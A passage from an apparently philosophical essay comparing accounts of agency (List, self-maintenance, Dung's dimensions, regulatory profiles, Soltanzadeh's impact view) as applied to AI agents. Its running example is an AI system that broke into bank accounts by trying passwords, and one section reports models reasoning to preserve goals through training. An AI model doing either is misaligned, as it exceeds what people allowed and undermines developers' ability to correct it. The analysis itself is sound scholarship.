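Keshet also considers four objections, including one from followers of Dennett and one from functionalists. Keshet replies to Dennett's followers that treating a system as if it had beliefs is only a way of predicting it. List can accept this reply, because he already distinguishes the evidence from what it is evidence for. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that matching someone's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about how the states inside a system affect one another, so this answer misses much of their view.

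Compatibilists think that a fully caused action can be free if it responds to reasons. Keshet says that correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But a system might respond to reasons through the correlations it has learned, as we do through neurons.

Keshet has a stronger reply to people who are impressed by models' moral arguments, because it rests on something anyone can observe. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. The system that robbed the bank could probably have written a decent essay against theft the same day. A human thief might have written one too, but we could expect him, unlike the system, to be embarrassed when shown it.

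### Agents as things that keep themselves going

Perhaps a thermometer can't be mistaken because nothing is at stake for it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, offer a test that explains how something could be at stake, and they do it without mentioning beliefs. They start from what many definitions have in common, which is that an agent is a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms. From there, their argument runs roughly like this:

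1. A system that does something by itself must set itself apart from its surroundings (individuality).
2. It must actively shape its exchanges with those surroundings (interactional asymmetry).
3. It must do so according to norms that come from its own organisation (normativity).
4. A system meets these conditions if it keeps itself in existence and adjusts its exchanges in ways that help it to do so.
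5. Such systems are therefore agents, and nothing else is.

The model case for the self-maintenance test is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its chemical reactions make the parts that the reactions need, including the membrane around them, so no observer has to decide where the bacterium ends. It will die without food, so sugar is good for it whatever anyone else thinks. It also changes how it swims in response to what it meets.

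Other cases each fail a different condition. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good by the kitten's own standards, but the cat provides it. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body but follows no norm of theirs. A gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue for individuality by pointing to a regress. We might group a table, a pen and a lamp into one system, a workplace, but this reflects only our own interests. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. This shows that some things must draw their own boundaries, but not that all agents must, because living observers could draw a boundary around a robot and end the regress.

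They express the difference between acting and undergoing in three equations. S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which the two affect each other:

- dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q
- dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q
- Δp = H(S), over a period T, where p is part of Q

The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both states. The asymmetry comes from Δp, a change the system itself makes to the conditions. If one person dives off a cliff and another falls off it, gravity accounts for nearly all of their motion in the air, but the diver used her own muscles to go from standing on the ground to falling. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a modeller often has some choice about what to treat as a condition or a state, so the equations alone aren't enough to decide a borderline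 case.

An obvious difficulty for the claim about norms is that people sometimes act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. But Barandiaran and colleagues extend self-maintenance from bodies to habits, which can sustain themselves because practising a habit strengthens it. A network of habits can form a self with its own standards, so a hunger striker may be maintaining a commitment at the expense of their body. On this view, being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so not being alive doesn't by itself rule out AI systems.

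### Whether tools and long tasks change the verdict

Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to language models and conclude that the models aren't agents. People make and maintain a model; it doesn't do this itself. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the trained network, the text passing through it or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing. The model has no norms of its own, because engineers chose the formula that shaped its output and bad output doesn't endanger the model. It runs only when prompted, although it gains some control over its course because each token it produces feeds into the next step.

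They therefore say that a model carries out operations rather than actions. An operation is a sequence of steps that somebody can interpret as serving an end, whereas an action gets its end from whoever performs it. In their view, even the meaning of the steps is borrowed. The model takes it from human writing, and then its own text guides what it produces next. A shopping list also has borrowed meaning, but it does nothing until a shopper reads it, while the system in the bank-account case carried out what it had written.

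Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to Leonard, the protagonist of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers give models similar aids when they add memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros warned that errors could accumulate once people were no longer involved. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it has about a 36% chance of completing fifty steps without an error. Systems that complete a week's worth of work must be correcting many of their own mistakes, and they often do this after a failed test or an error message, without anyone asking them to.

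This makes it more plausible that an AI agent shapes its exchanges with its surroundings, but it does little to support the agent's individuality or normativity. When a password fails, the system in the bank-account case tries another, but if every password failed, nothing would happen to the system. The user set the goal, and the company would keep the servers running either way. A model's success does help to keep it going, in that companies retain models that please customers and retire the rest, but the same is true of toasters, which are not agents.

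The verdict might change if the system spent the stolen money on renting the computers it ran on, repaired its own software, and would break down if the money ran out. Money would then be good for it in roughly the way sugar is good for a bacterium. It would also be far more dangerous. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of such autonomy may be an intended safety feature, since a system that can create its own norms can also revolt.

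### Models that reason about their own training

Something closer to self-maintenance might already happen during training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai trains its model GLM-5.3 partly by having it attempt tasks in simulated workspaces and learn from the attempts. The model's actions in one attempt can therefore affect how later versions behave.

The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect future checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and that some models describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. A model that reasoned this way might protect the goals its developers intended, but it could equally preserve bad ones.

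On List's test, this is evidence of agency if the reasoning guides what the model does, because the model would then represent both a fact about its training and a result to aim for. But written reasoning is hard to interpret. Researchers at OpenAI found that their own models' reasoning about tests and training could become so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A model could also recognise a test but be wrong about what the test rewarded.

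It would matter more for the self-maintenance test if a goal made the model behave in a way that led training to strengthen the goal, and the stronger goal then produced more of that behaviour, forming a self-sustaining habit. It wouldn't matter much that the goal first came from the developers, since people also get many of their norms from others and make them their own. But a model can reason about such a loop without being in one. Researchers could test for the loop by suppressing that reasoning in some training runs and checking whether the goal survived less often.

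### A bacterium, a baby, a company and a bank robbery

The bacterium is clearly an agent on the self-maintenance test but probably not on List's. It responds only to changes in sugar concentration, by altering how its flagella rotate, and biologists can explain this without saying that it believes there is more sugar ahead. Some philosophers would still call it an agent. Wong cites Tyler Burge, who thinks that certain single-celled organisms act in a primitive way because the whole organism coordinates its behavior.

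A baby who crawls after a ball passes both tests, even though she can't yet answer when asked why. Both tests therefore work better for small children than Anscombe's does. A newborn is harder to classify. Much of what newborns do is reflex, which we can explain without beliefs. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how reflexes fit their definition, but their test does at least separate what a baby does from what happens to her. Being carried to the cot happens to her, just as being warmed happens to the kitten.

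Companies pass List's test because economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents that pursue profit. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen doubts that this always helps. When a group votes on connected questions, members may misstate their views on one question to get their way on another. The group can then end up with false beliefs, and treating it as an agent won't help us predict what it does.

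In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares an intention-based concept of agency with the self-maintenance approach and argues that only the self-maintenance approach can show that groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents. This might work for a bakery, which has to sell bread to pay its bakers, but it works less well for a shell company, which exists because someone registered it.

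The two tests differ most on the bank-account case. By List's test, the AI system is probably an agent, and emptying the accounts was its action. By the self-maintenance test, the system only carried out an operation, and if anyone acted, it was one of the people involved or perhaps a hybrid of people and machine. List's test is more useful to an investigator who wants to predict what a copy of the system will do. It also gives her no reason to expect human scruples, because a system can have beliefs and goals without having scruples. Both definitions would still apply if engineers built AI differently, whereas Keshet's argument would need rewriting if they stopped using systems that predict tokens.

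Self-maintenance is more relevant to what we might owe a thing. Something that can do well or badly by its own standards is at least a candidate for our concern, while a system that only pursues a goal may have nothing to lose. But few people think that bacteria have rights, so self-maintenance can't be enough. Neither test helps the bank recover its money, because List's test leads to a system with no assets, and the self-maintenance test excludes the system without identifying which of the people to sue.

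## Agency as a matter of degree

List's test and the self-maintenance test give opposite results for the bank break-in, and neither allows something to be partly an agent. Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to ask for a single verdict. A dog has some of the abilities that make us call a healthy adult an agent, and a coding agent has others. On this approach, we should describe which of these abilities a thing has, and to what degree, rather than look for one feature that makes it an agent.

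### A machine made of matchboxes

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes three criteria for agency, none of which mentions minds. An agent is interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other. It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus. It is also adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it learns from experience. An ordinary thermostat meets only the first criterion. It responds to the temperature and affects it, but it changes state only when the temperature changes, and it always follows the same rule.

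Whether a thing meets these criteria depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders call this choice the level of abstraction. For example, a collector, a mechanic and an insurer discussing the same car would each notice different things, such as how many owners it has had, the state of the engine or the price of spare parts.

A good example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. On Menace's turn, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the bead drawn for each move. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back with one more of the same colour,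 and after a win, with three more. Bad moves become rarer, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make moves with no visible cause, but can't tell whether it learns. At this level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria for an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions finds that one fixed rule covers everything and only the number of beads changes. At that level Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

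AI agents raise the same difficulty. Suppose a coding agent makes a mistake on Monday, saves a note about it, and avoids the mistake on Tuesday. A developer who sees only the finished code will say that it learned. An engineer who also reads the notes can say that an unchanged model received a different input. By these criteria, the same system is an agent under the developer's description but not under the engineer's.

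### Agency without intelligence

Floridi later used this undemanding idea of agency to describe AI as a whole. Floridi (2023) argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models process text with extraordinary success but without any intelligence or understanding. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of one of his talks, describes this as "a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence".

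He attributes the success partly to people adapting the world to the machines. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* illustrates this with a dishwasher, which gets plates as clean as a person would by a very different process. It can do this because it works inside a closed box that suits it. People have also moved much of their lives into digital form, which suits software. The AI system in the bank-account case didn't need hands to rob a bank, because the bank already kept its money as computer records.

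Floridi's evidence in 2023 included the models' false statements and failures at elementary logic and simple mathematics. Such failures are weak evidence about systems that can now finish a week of skilled work. Floridi could reply that success doesn't prove understanding either, but he would then need a different argument, perhaps one like Keshet's about whether a model's states mean anything to it.

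*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* reverses his claim. It disputes that the models lack intelligence and asks whether they are agents, since an agent is something that things can be "up to". The two views are easier to reconcile if agency has several parts. For example, a language model without tools may reason well but be unable to change anything outside the conversation.

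### Dung's five dimensions

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes an agent by its position on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

A thing is goal-directed, in a minimal sense, if there are states that it aims for in many situations and restores when something disturbs them, so that crediting it with a goal helps us predict it. A pocket calculator doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't keep seeking anything. A thing is more goal-directed if it separately represents how good various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses by combining the two. Something that acts out of habit repeats what has worked. Psychologists can tell goal-directed action from habit by training an animal to press a lever for food and then making that food unappealing to it. If the animal goes on pressing as before, it is acting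 out of habit.

Autonomy is the ability to function without deliberate outside intervention. Animals start moving by themselves, whereas ChatGPT waits for a prompt. A system is also more autonomous if it relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designers built in. This criterion comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, found that many other authors use it too.

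Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without somebody else's help. It is lowest when a person has to carry out whatever the system suggests, higher when the system acts and a person supervises, and highest when the system acts on the physical world without help or supervision. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have little efficacy. They are still agents and score highly on everything else.

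Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. A system shows evidence of planning when it gives up something now for a more important goal later. Dung counts this only if the system has learned that some steps are useful for reaching others. A chatbot that can't carry anything over from one conversation to the next gets a lower rating.

Dung uses "intentionality" to mean the ability to act for reasons. He thinks it is enough to have beliefs, to be able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or revise them as a result. The beliefs must respond to new evidence and combine with different goals. For example, the belief that it is raining may lead one person to take an umbrella and another to put out a bucket. Dung doesn't require consciousness, and admits that this is controversial. This dimension is close to the standard conception of agency, which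 therefore becomes only one part of his account.

### A thermostat, a chess program, a dog and a coding agent

The following ratings apply Dung's definitions to four examples. They are illustrative judgments, not measurements. The chess program is a traditional one with a scoring formula written by its programmers, and the coding agent is a typical one from 2026.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Dog | Coding agent |
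|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline | Medium | High | High |
| Autonomy | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Efficacy | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Planning | None | None | Low | High |
| Intentionality | None | None | Low | Disputed |

The thermostat restores the temperature when an open window disturbs it, but describing warmth as its goal adds little to what we could learn from the wiring diagram. It runs without prompting but learns nothing. It ranks above the chess program on efficacy because it switches the heating on without anyone's help, though it controls only that one switch. It doesn't plan, and nothing in it needs to be called a belief.

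Dung thinks we can understand a chess program better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen, though List would disagree. The program also compares the values of possible outcomes, but only within one game. It waits for its opponent, relies on what its programmers built in, and affects only a board on a screen. It may search twenty moves ahead, so its low rating for planning looks absurd. The rating is low because its programmers built this ability in, and a program that had learned chess by playing against itself would get a higher one. If the ratings are meant to predict what the program will do, this rule is hard to defend, because the opponent loses whether the ability was built in or learned.

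Dogs pursue many goals, pick up new ones and act without waiting for instructions. Dung expects all mammals to have at least a minimal ability to plan. A dog probably has beliefs, such as that its lead is behind the door, but shows little sign of reflecting on its reasons for wanting a walk.

The coding agent keeps working towards a result when its first attempts fail. To find out whether this is more than habit, a tester could leave a message in the project's files saying that the company has cancelled a feature, and see whether the agent abandons the work that only served that feature. The agent usually starts when somebody gives it a task, but it can then proceed for many steps, using what it finds. It changes files directly, but a developer often reviews the changes, so its efficacy would rise if the developer let it publish code unreviewed. Its rating for planning is based on its ability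 to finish tasks that take people days. It can also criticize its own reasons in writing and change course afterwards, but a good criticism is evidence of intentionality only if it caused the change. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to look inside the model, or alter the criticism and see whether the agent still changed course.

### Profiles for regulators

Dung wanted to compare minds as well as machines, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) aims to help governments and companies decide how closely to supervise AI systems. It rates a system's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and doesn't require the system to have mental states like ours.

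They adapt their autonomy scale from the one for self-driving cars. At level 0, a system does only what its user dictates. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but needs the user for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. Goal complexity also runs from 0 to 5, from having no goal, through pursuing one goal directly, to managing many subgoals. One sign of goal complexity is the length of task a system can complete, which METR measures. At the top level, a system can also generate its own goals and interpret vague instructions. The system in the bank-account case interpreted the vague instruction "Generate money quickly", but a high rating doesn't guarantee a good interpretation. Generality is the range of tasks and settings a system can handle, so a chess program has almost none.

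Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's efficacy by combining how much it can change with where it operates. Their three environments are simulated, mediated (the system acts through people), and physical (the environment contains tangible objects). A system with limited powers in a physical environment gets a 3, and so does one with moderate powers in a mediated environment. The bank break-in doesn't fit any of these environments, because the accounts were real, the system didn't act through people, and it never touched an object. They describe their matrix as provisional, and it evidently needs another type of environment.

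They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades becomes far more efficacious when somebody lets it place them. A profile therefore describes a model as people have set it up, and goes out of date when they change its permissions.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) argues that the usual tests of AI agents mix agency with intelligence because they count how many tasks a system completes. It proposes three other dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, for example by insisting on the same standard of quality whether or not the job needs it. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking. Goal persistence is how strongly it keeps pursuing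 a goal when it meets obstacles, changing its methods but not the goal. The bank robber would rate highly on persistence if it kept finding new ways in, and highly on independence because it never asked whether the user wanted something legal.

Boddy and Joseph also want to adjust these traits from inside the model. Researchers would first find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to, say, independence. They would then add some of it while the model runs:

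h ← h + αv

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction, and α is how far to push. A system in a power station might have low independence and high persistence. Boddy and Joseph say the proposal still needs testing. Intelligence may be harder to exclude than they hope, since a system has to be fairly clever to find another method when the first one fails.

### Whether there still has to be a line

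In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that something with a few agent-like qualities is still categorically different from an agent. When we take something to be an agent, we treat it differently. We can't predict every move of a cat that likes pushing things off tables, but we know what to expect and stop leaving mugs there. They also say that we rely on machines but trust people. They worry that if we took language models to be agents like us, we would drop precautions we still need.

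That danger is real, but it comes from assuming that every agent is like us. A detailed profile of a system guards against that assumption better than a yes-or-no answer about whether it is an agent. Trust is also a matter of degree. Banks require a second signature on large payments even though their employees are clearly agents.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil decide whether a system is an agent by asking whether its actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and done as an individual, on the ways it can act, and on its environment. In 2024 they concluded that language models weren't yet agents, but that systems with added memory and tools might become agents. However, a system can retain more or less of its history, so anyone using their test also has to decide how much is enough.

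Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are answering Symons and Abumusab (2024), who think in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that a sharp line between agents and non-agents hinders ethics. If a car crashes on autopilot, we have to separate its decisions from the driver's before we can blame the driver or the developers, and the decisions a car can make competently differ between an empty highway and a city centre. Agency also varies in kind. A car may steer superbly without accounting for the fact that mounting the pavement for an ambulance is expected in Lisbon but would alarm people in San Francisco. Symons and Abumusab count chatbots as minimal social agents because they affect friendships, purchases and politics by talking to people.

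Their examples show that we need to know what each part of a system controls, but it is less clear that we need to call that control agency. Anti-lock brakes, which they also discuss, release and reapply brake pressure faster than any driver could, so we shouldn't blame the driver for those adjustments. We can work that out without deciding that the brakes are agents to a small degree.

Symons and Abumusab also rely on a threshold, but they place it differently from Barandiaran and Almendros. They apply the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues to chatbots and find that chatbots satisfy them, partly because engineers give chatbots rules for conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros used the same conditions to exclude language models, because they hold that the rules have to come from the system itself.

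Dung explicitly sets a threshold for agency. He argues that the other four dimensions matter only in something that pursues goals, so anything without minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent. By this standard, bacteria and chess programs are agents. The thermostat's goal-directedness is borderline, and if it falls below the threshold, its other ratings drop to zero. A defender of degrees could accept a different threshold for each purpose. For example, blood alcohol is a matter of degree, but the law still sets a limit for driving, and people don't think that limit reveals what drunkenness is.

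### Whether the ratings add up

Under Dung's rule, A has more agency than B if and only if A rates at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. By the illustrative ratings, the dog has more agency than the thermostat or the chess program. The dog and the coding agent can't be ranked against each other, because the dog rates higher on autonomy and the coding agent rates higher on planning.

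For most purposes this is no loss, but it would matter to Boddy and Joseph, who want regulators to set maximum levels of agency and insurers to price it. Regulators could still set a separate limit for each dimension, as they do for the height and weight of lorries. An insurer needs a single price, but once there have been enough claims, it can base that price on which traits lead to expensive ones.

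Combining ratings from different authors is riskier, because they use the same words for different things. Floridi and Sanders would call a music box autonomous if it keeps playing after someone winds it, since its state changes without further stimulus. Dung would disagree, because the box needs winding and never learns a new tune. Authors also use different words for similar things. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* found that one author had coined "temporal coherence" for something close to what others had discussed as long-term memory.

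### Who chooses the frame

Menace was an agent only to people who couldn't see into its boxes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues more generally that measuring any system's agency requires first choosing a frame of reference. One objection is that this makes agency a measure of our ignorance. If a neuroscientist could read your brain as easily as Michie could count beads, it would be strange to conclude that you had stopped being an agent.

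Floridi answers that people can compare levels of abstraction and judge how well each suits a purpose, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Dung instead thinks that goals are real patterns in behaviour, even though we have to take a certain point of view to notice them. Likewise, opening the matchboxes shows someone how Menace improves but doesn't change the fact that it has improved.

A measurement that depends on a frame of reference isn't necessarily arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but speed limits can be enforced because everyone measures against the road. Agency has no such agreed standard, and people may have reasons to prefer one frame to another. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. A designer who wanted to avoid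 responsibility would describe the program as users see it, as something that learns and behaves in unexpected ways. Lawyers for a bank suing over a break-in would describe the same program as code that a company wrote and sold.

### Where profiles help

Profiles help predict what a system will do. An investigator who knows that a system is persistent, plans well and seldom asks for permission can expect it to try again, and can see what to change. Dung suggests that a system without autonomy or efficacy is less able to accumulate power against people's wishes, because people could notice and stop helping it, although it might still deceive them. Most of these dimensions would still apply if engineers built AI differently, but Boddy and Joseph's method of measuring theirs depends on finding the right directions inside a model.

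A profile helps only indirectly to find someone to answer for a harm. If a company raised a system from level 3 to level 5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of autonomy, somebody there presumably approved the change and would be worth questioning. But the rating doesn't determine what that person owed to the bank. A profile doesn't settle questions about rights either. Dung denies that minimal goal-directedness is enough for a being to matter morally, and says only that the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them might be.

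A profile is not enough to distinguish deeds from events, because it describes what a system can generally do, not what it did on a particular occasion. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database. It may have chosen to do so to free up space, or a fault in the scaffold may have run an old command twice. The agent's profile would be the same in both cases, just as yours is the same whether you wave or your arm moves in your sleep because somebody tickles you.

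## Agency as impact

A profile shows what a coding agent can generally do, but not whether it made a difference when a customer's database disappeared. Sadjad Soltanzadeh, a researcher at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, argues that something is an agent in a particular situation if it affects what people do there. He and Klaudia Klonowska presented an early version of this account at a 2022 workshop, and their abstract appears in its programme, *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2022). The full version is his article *A Metaphysical Account of Agency for Technology Governance*, which the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Metaphysics of Agency* (2024) summarises.

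Soltanzadeh wants a concept of agency that explains how people and machines work together and that can guide the rules for technology. He doesn't claim to have discovered what agency really is, and he accepts other concepts for other purposes. He thinks capacity-based accounts are well suited to human rights, for example. A slave and a feudal lord have the same capacity to reason and choose, which is a good basis for saying they have the same rights. He objects only to using these accounts to decide how to govern machines.

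### Three arguments against relying on capacities

Many rules and guidelines for AI require a human to supervise the system. Supporters of this requirement usually say that people can reason, understand a situation and judge what matters. Most capacity-based accounts hold that these capacities make people agents. Soltanzadeh gives three arguments against relying on these capacities.

Soltanzadeh argues that some of these capacities don't belong to the person alone. A doctor can't see a gallstone through a patient's skin, and an ultrasound machine can't decide whether the patient needs an operation, but together they can diagnose gallstones. He concludes that we can't trace such a decision back to either the doctor or the machine alone. If so, this is a problem for the tracing condition of meaningful human control. He also thinks "control" is a misleading word, because it suggests that one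 side directs the other, whereas the machine also shapes what the doctor decides.

His conclusion about tracing is too strong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only one responsible human somewhere in the chain of design and use, and that could be the hospital manager who bought the scanner. The argument is stronger against the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to human reasons. Suppose a doctor wants to operate because the scanner's software has marked a shadow as suspicious. The software then fits the doctor's reasons, but only because it supplied them.

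He next argues that machines can erode the capacities of the people who supervise them. People tend to rely too much on a computer's advice and to discount their own senses when the two conflict, which psychologists call automation bias. They also lose skills they no longer practise, which is called deskilling. A doctor appointed by a hospital to catch the software's mistakes may lose the ability to do so after some years. Someone who holds a capacity-based account can accept all of this, and may add that deskilling worries us because the lost capacity was important.

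Soltanzadeh's remaining argument, which he considers the most fundamental, is that other capacities may determine what happens even when a person's skills are intact. An operator can stay alert and weigh the evidence, but she can also get tired, frightened or bored, and nobody can employ her judgment without also bringing in these other capacities. He thinks the problem arises from the way people and machines work together, so he doesn't expect more accurate systems to solve it.

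These arguments are effective against a policy of adding a human supervisor and assuming that the system is now safe, but less so against the standard conception. Nobody who holds that conception thinks that agents always use their best judgment, and a drowsy operator who approves the wrong target is still an agent, though a bad one. But Soltanzadeh does show that a regulator can know that the operator is an agent in this sense without knowing whether she had any effect on the outcome.

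In the 2022 talk, Klonowska and Soltanzadeh also argued that AI systems far exceed people at storing information and recognising patterns, so fewer and fewer capacities belong only to people. That matters to anyone who wants agency to be exclusively human, but List doesn't want this and would count more machines as agents.

### When only the combination acts

If the doctor and the scanner make the diagnosis together, perhaps only the pair is an agent. Several theorists have suggested something like this. The sociologist Bruno Latour counts anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs as an agent, and he treats networks of people and things as more basic than their members. The philosopher Karen Barad holds that relationships come before the things they relate, and that agency belongs to the relationships. The philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that agency is spread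 over people and their tools and is never purely human or purely technical.

Soltanzadeh reads all three as saying that when people and technology produce an outcome together, only the hybrid is an agent. This reading fits Latour least well, because a speed bump that slows traffic seems to be an agent on its own by his definition.

The view that only hybrids are agents is awkward for the law, which has to hold particular people liable. A court can order a surgeon to pay damages, but it can't send the bill to a surgeon-and-scanner. Soltanzadeh also argues that it is impossible to say where a hybrid ends:

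1. A radar operator and a radar detect an incoming missile. On this view, only the pair is an agent.
2. The pair reports to a commander, who has an anti-missile system. They all belong to a military unit, so now only the unit is an agent and the pair is not.
3. The unit is part of an army, and the army fights alongside its allies. Each time we notice a larger hybrid, the smaller one stops being an agent.
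4. We end up with a single agent that is too large for anyone to regulate or learn anything from.

A supporter could try to stop this growth by first asking which outcome we want to explain. If we ask what detected the missile, the hybrid is the operator and the radar. If we ask what shot it down, the hybrid is the unit. This is sensible, but it means the operator and the radar together are an agent, even though they belong to something larger. Once we allow that, it is hard to see why the operator can't be an agent as well.

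### Asteroids, hermits and dice

Soltanzadeh defines agents as impactful entities, where an entity can be a person, an object, an organisation or a hybrid. As it stands, this definition is far too broad. An asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way has an impact, but calling it an agent is not useful.

Soltanzadeh excludes the asteroid by looking at the people who attribute agency, rather than at whether the asteroid has beliefs or goals. An impact counts only if it influences what those people perceive, decide or do. The asteroid plays no part in anything human beings do, so for us it isn't an agent. Neither is an alien hermit who spends its life on a remote planet thinking about its solitude, even if it is cleverer than any of us. Most capacity-based accounts would count the hermit as an agent.

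Agency in this sense is something people attribute to a thing rather than a property it has. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, also reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual, an assumption they find in decades of AI research. They are interested in when people ascribe agency to something else.

Soltanzadeh denies that people can make a thing an agent just by calling it one. He draws on the American pragmatists William James and John Dewey, for whom what is real to a person depends on that person's experience and activities. Whether a thing plays a role in your activities depends on your point of view, because they are your activities, but you can't change that role at will. For example, a manager who always follows the scheduling software can't stop it from being an agent by insisting that it is only a tool.

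For Soltanzadeh, whether something is an agent depends on its impact. A die is an agent when somebody rolls it to decide which friend to visit, but not when it lies unused in a drawer. Suppose two doctors examine the same patient with the same ultrasound machine, which produces identical images both times. One doctor bases her diagnosis on the images, while the other ignores them and relies on his own judgment and a blood test. The machine is an agent only in the first consultation. The same applies to people. One company may use a technician's ideas about safe design in its products while another discards them, and her status as an agent then differs between the two companies.

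A thing's capacities still limit what it can affect. A vacuum cleaner can't recommend chess moves, so it can't influence anyone in that way. But different impacts depend on different capacities, so Soltanzadeh concludes that no fixed list of capacities could define an agent.

### Levels and channels

In the missile example, the radar is an agent because it affects what the operator sees. The operator and the radar together are an agent because they affect what the commander believes, and the commander is an agent because she decides to fire. The whole unit is also an agent because shooting down the missile affects the enemy's tactics. Soltanzadeh calls these levels of agency. Finding an agent at one level doesn't remove the agents at another, so his account avoids the endless growth of the hybrid. An investigator can also extend a hybrid into the past to include the engineers who designed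 the radar.

He then distinguishes six channels through which something can have an impact. The first four operate while people use a system, and the last two usually operate beforehand and elsewhere.

| Channel | How it has an impact | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Forming an intention for the hybrid to achieve | A doctor decides that a patient needs surgery |
| Sensation | Gathering information | A scanner and its operator produce images |
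| Evaluation | Processing information and judging what it means | Software or a specialist identifies cancer cells |
| Action | Changing the state of things | A surgeon operates |
| Design | Determining what a system can do and how people have to use it | A manufacturer decides what the scanner displays |
| Regulation | Deliberately setting norms, from office rules to treaties | A hospital requires a second opinion |

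One person can use several channels, as when a doctor both reads the scan and performs the operation. A channel can also contain a smaller hybrid, such as the laboratory that produced the blood test. Action in this scheme doesn't require intention, so a missile acts when it destroys its target. Some form of action is always necessary, because a decision to operate has no effect until somebody carries it out.

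Design matters most with complicated machines. People use small tools in ways nobody planned, like tightening a screw with a credit card, but they mostly use a radar or scanner as the manufacturer instructs in a manual or training course. Regulation covers only rules that somebody sets deliberately. Soltanzadeh accepts that emotions and cultural expectations also influence decisions, but leaves them to empirical research. He adds that rules have much less impact if nobody enforces them.

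On this view, a thing that has more impact has more agency. For example, a group of tourists might consult maps, ask local people for directions and discuss the best route, but usually end up following one bossy member. That person has the most agency in the group.

Comparing impacts is harder when they come through different channels. People have traditionally ranked goal setting highest. A commander who orders a soldier to shoot something down seems to have more agency than the soldier or the gun, and criminal law attaches great weight to intent. Soltanzadeh thinks AI can reverse this ranking. If a commander approves whatever an AI system identifies as a threat, the system has more agency than she does because its evaluation determines what she aims at, even though she formally makes the decision.

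In the bank-account case, the user set the overall goal, but the AI system had a large impact through evaluation and action. It also set its own intermediate goals, such as getting past a particular password check. On Soltanzadeh's account, the system is clearly an agent, which makes the idea appealing. The difficulty is that the user, the company that designed the system and the bank whose security failed are agents too, so we would still have to work out how much each contributed.

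### A hundred diagnoses

Soltanzadeh describes degrees of agency but doesn't say how to measure them. The figures below are invented to show how someone might try. Two doctors each make 100 diagnoses with the same software. For each diagnosis, they write down their own opinion, read the software's advice, and then decide.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and software agreed from the start | 80 | 80 |
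| They disagreed and the doctor followed the software | 2 | 18 |
| They disagreed and the doctor kept to the first opinion | 18 | 2 |

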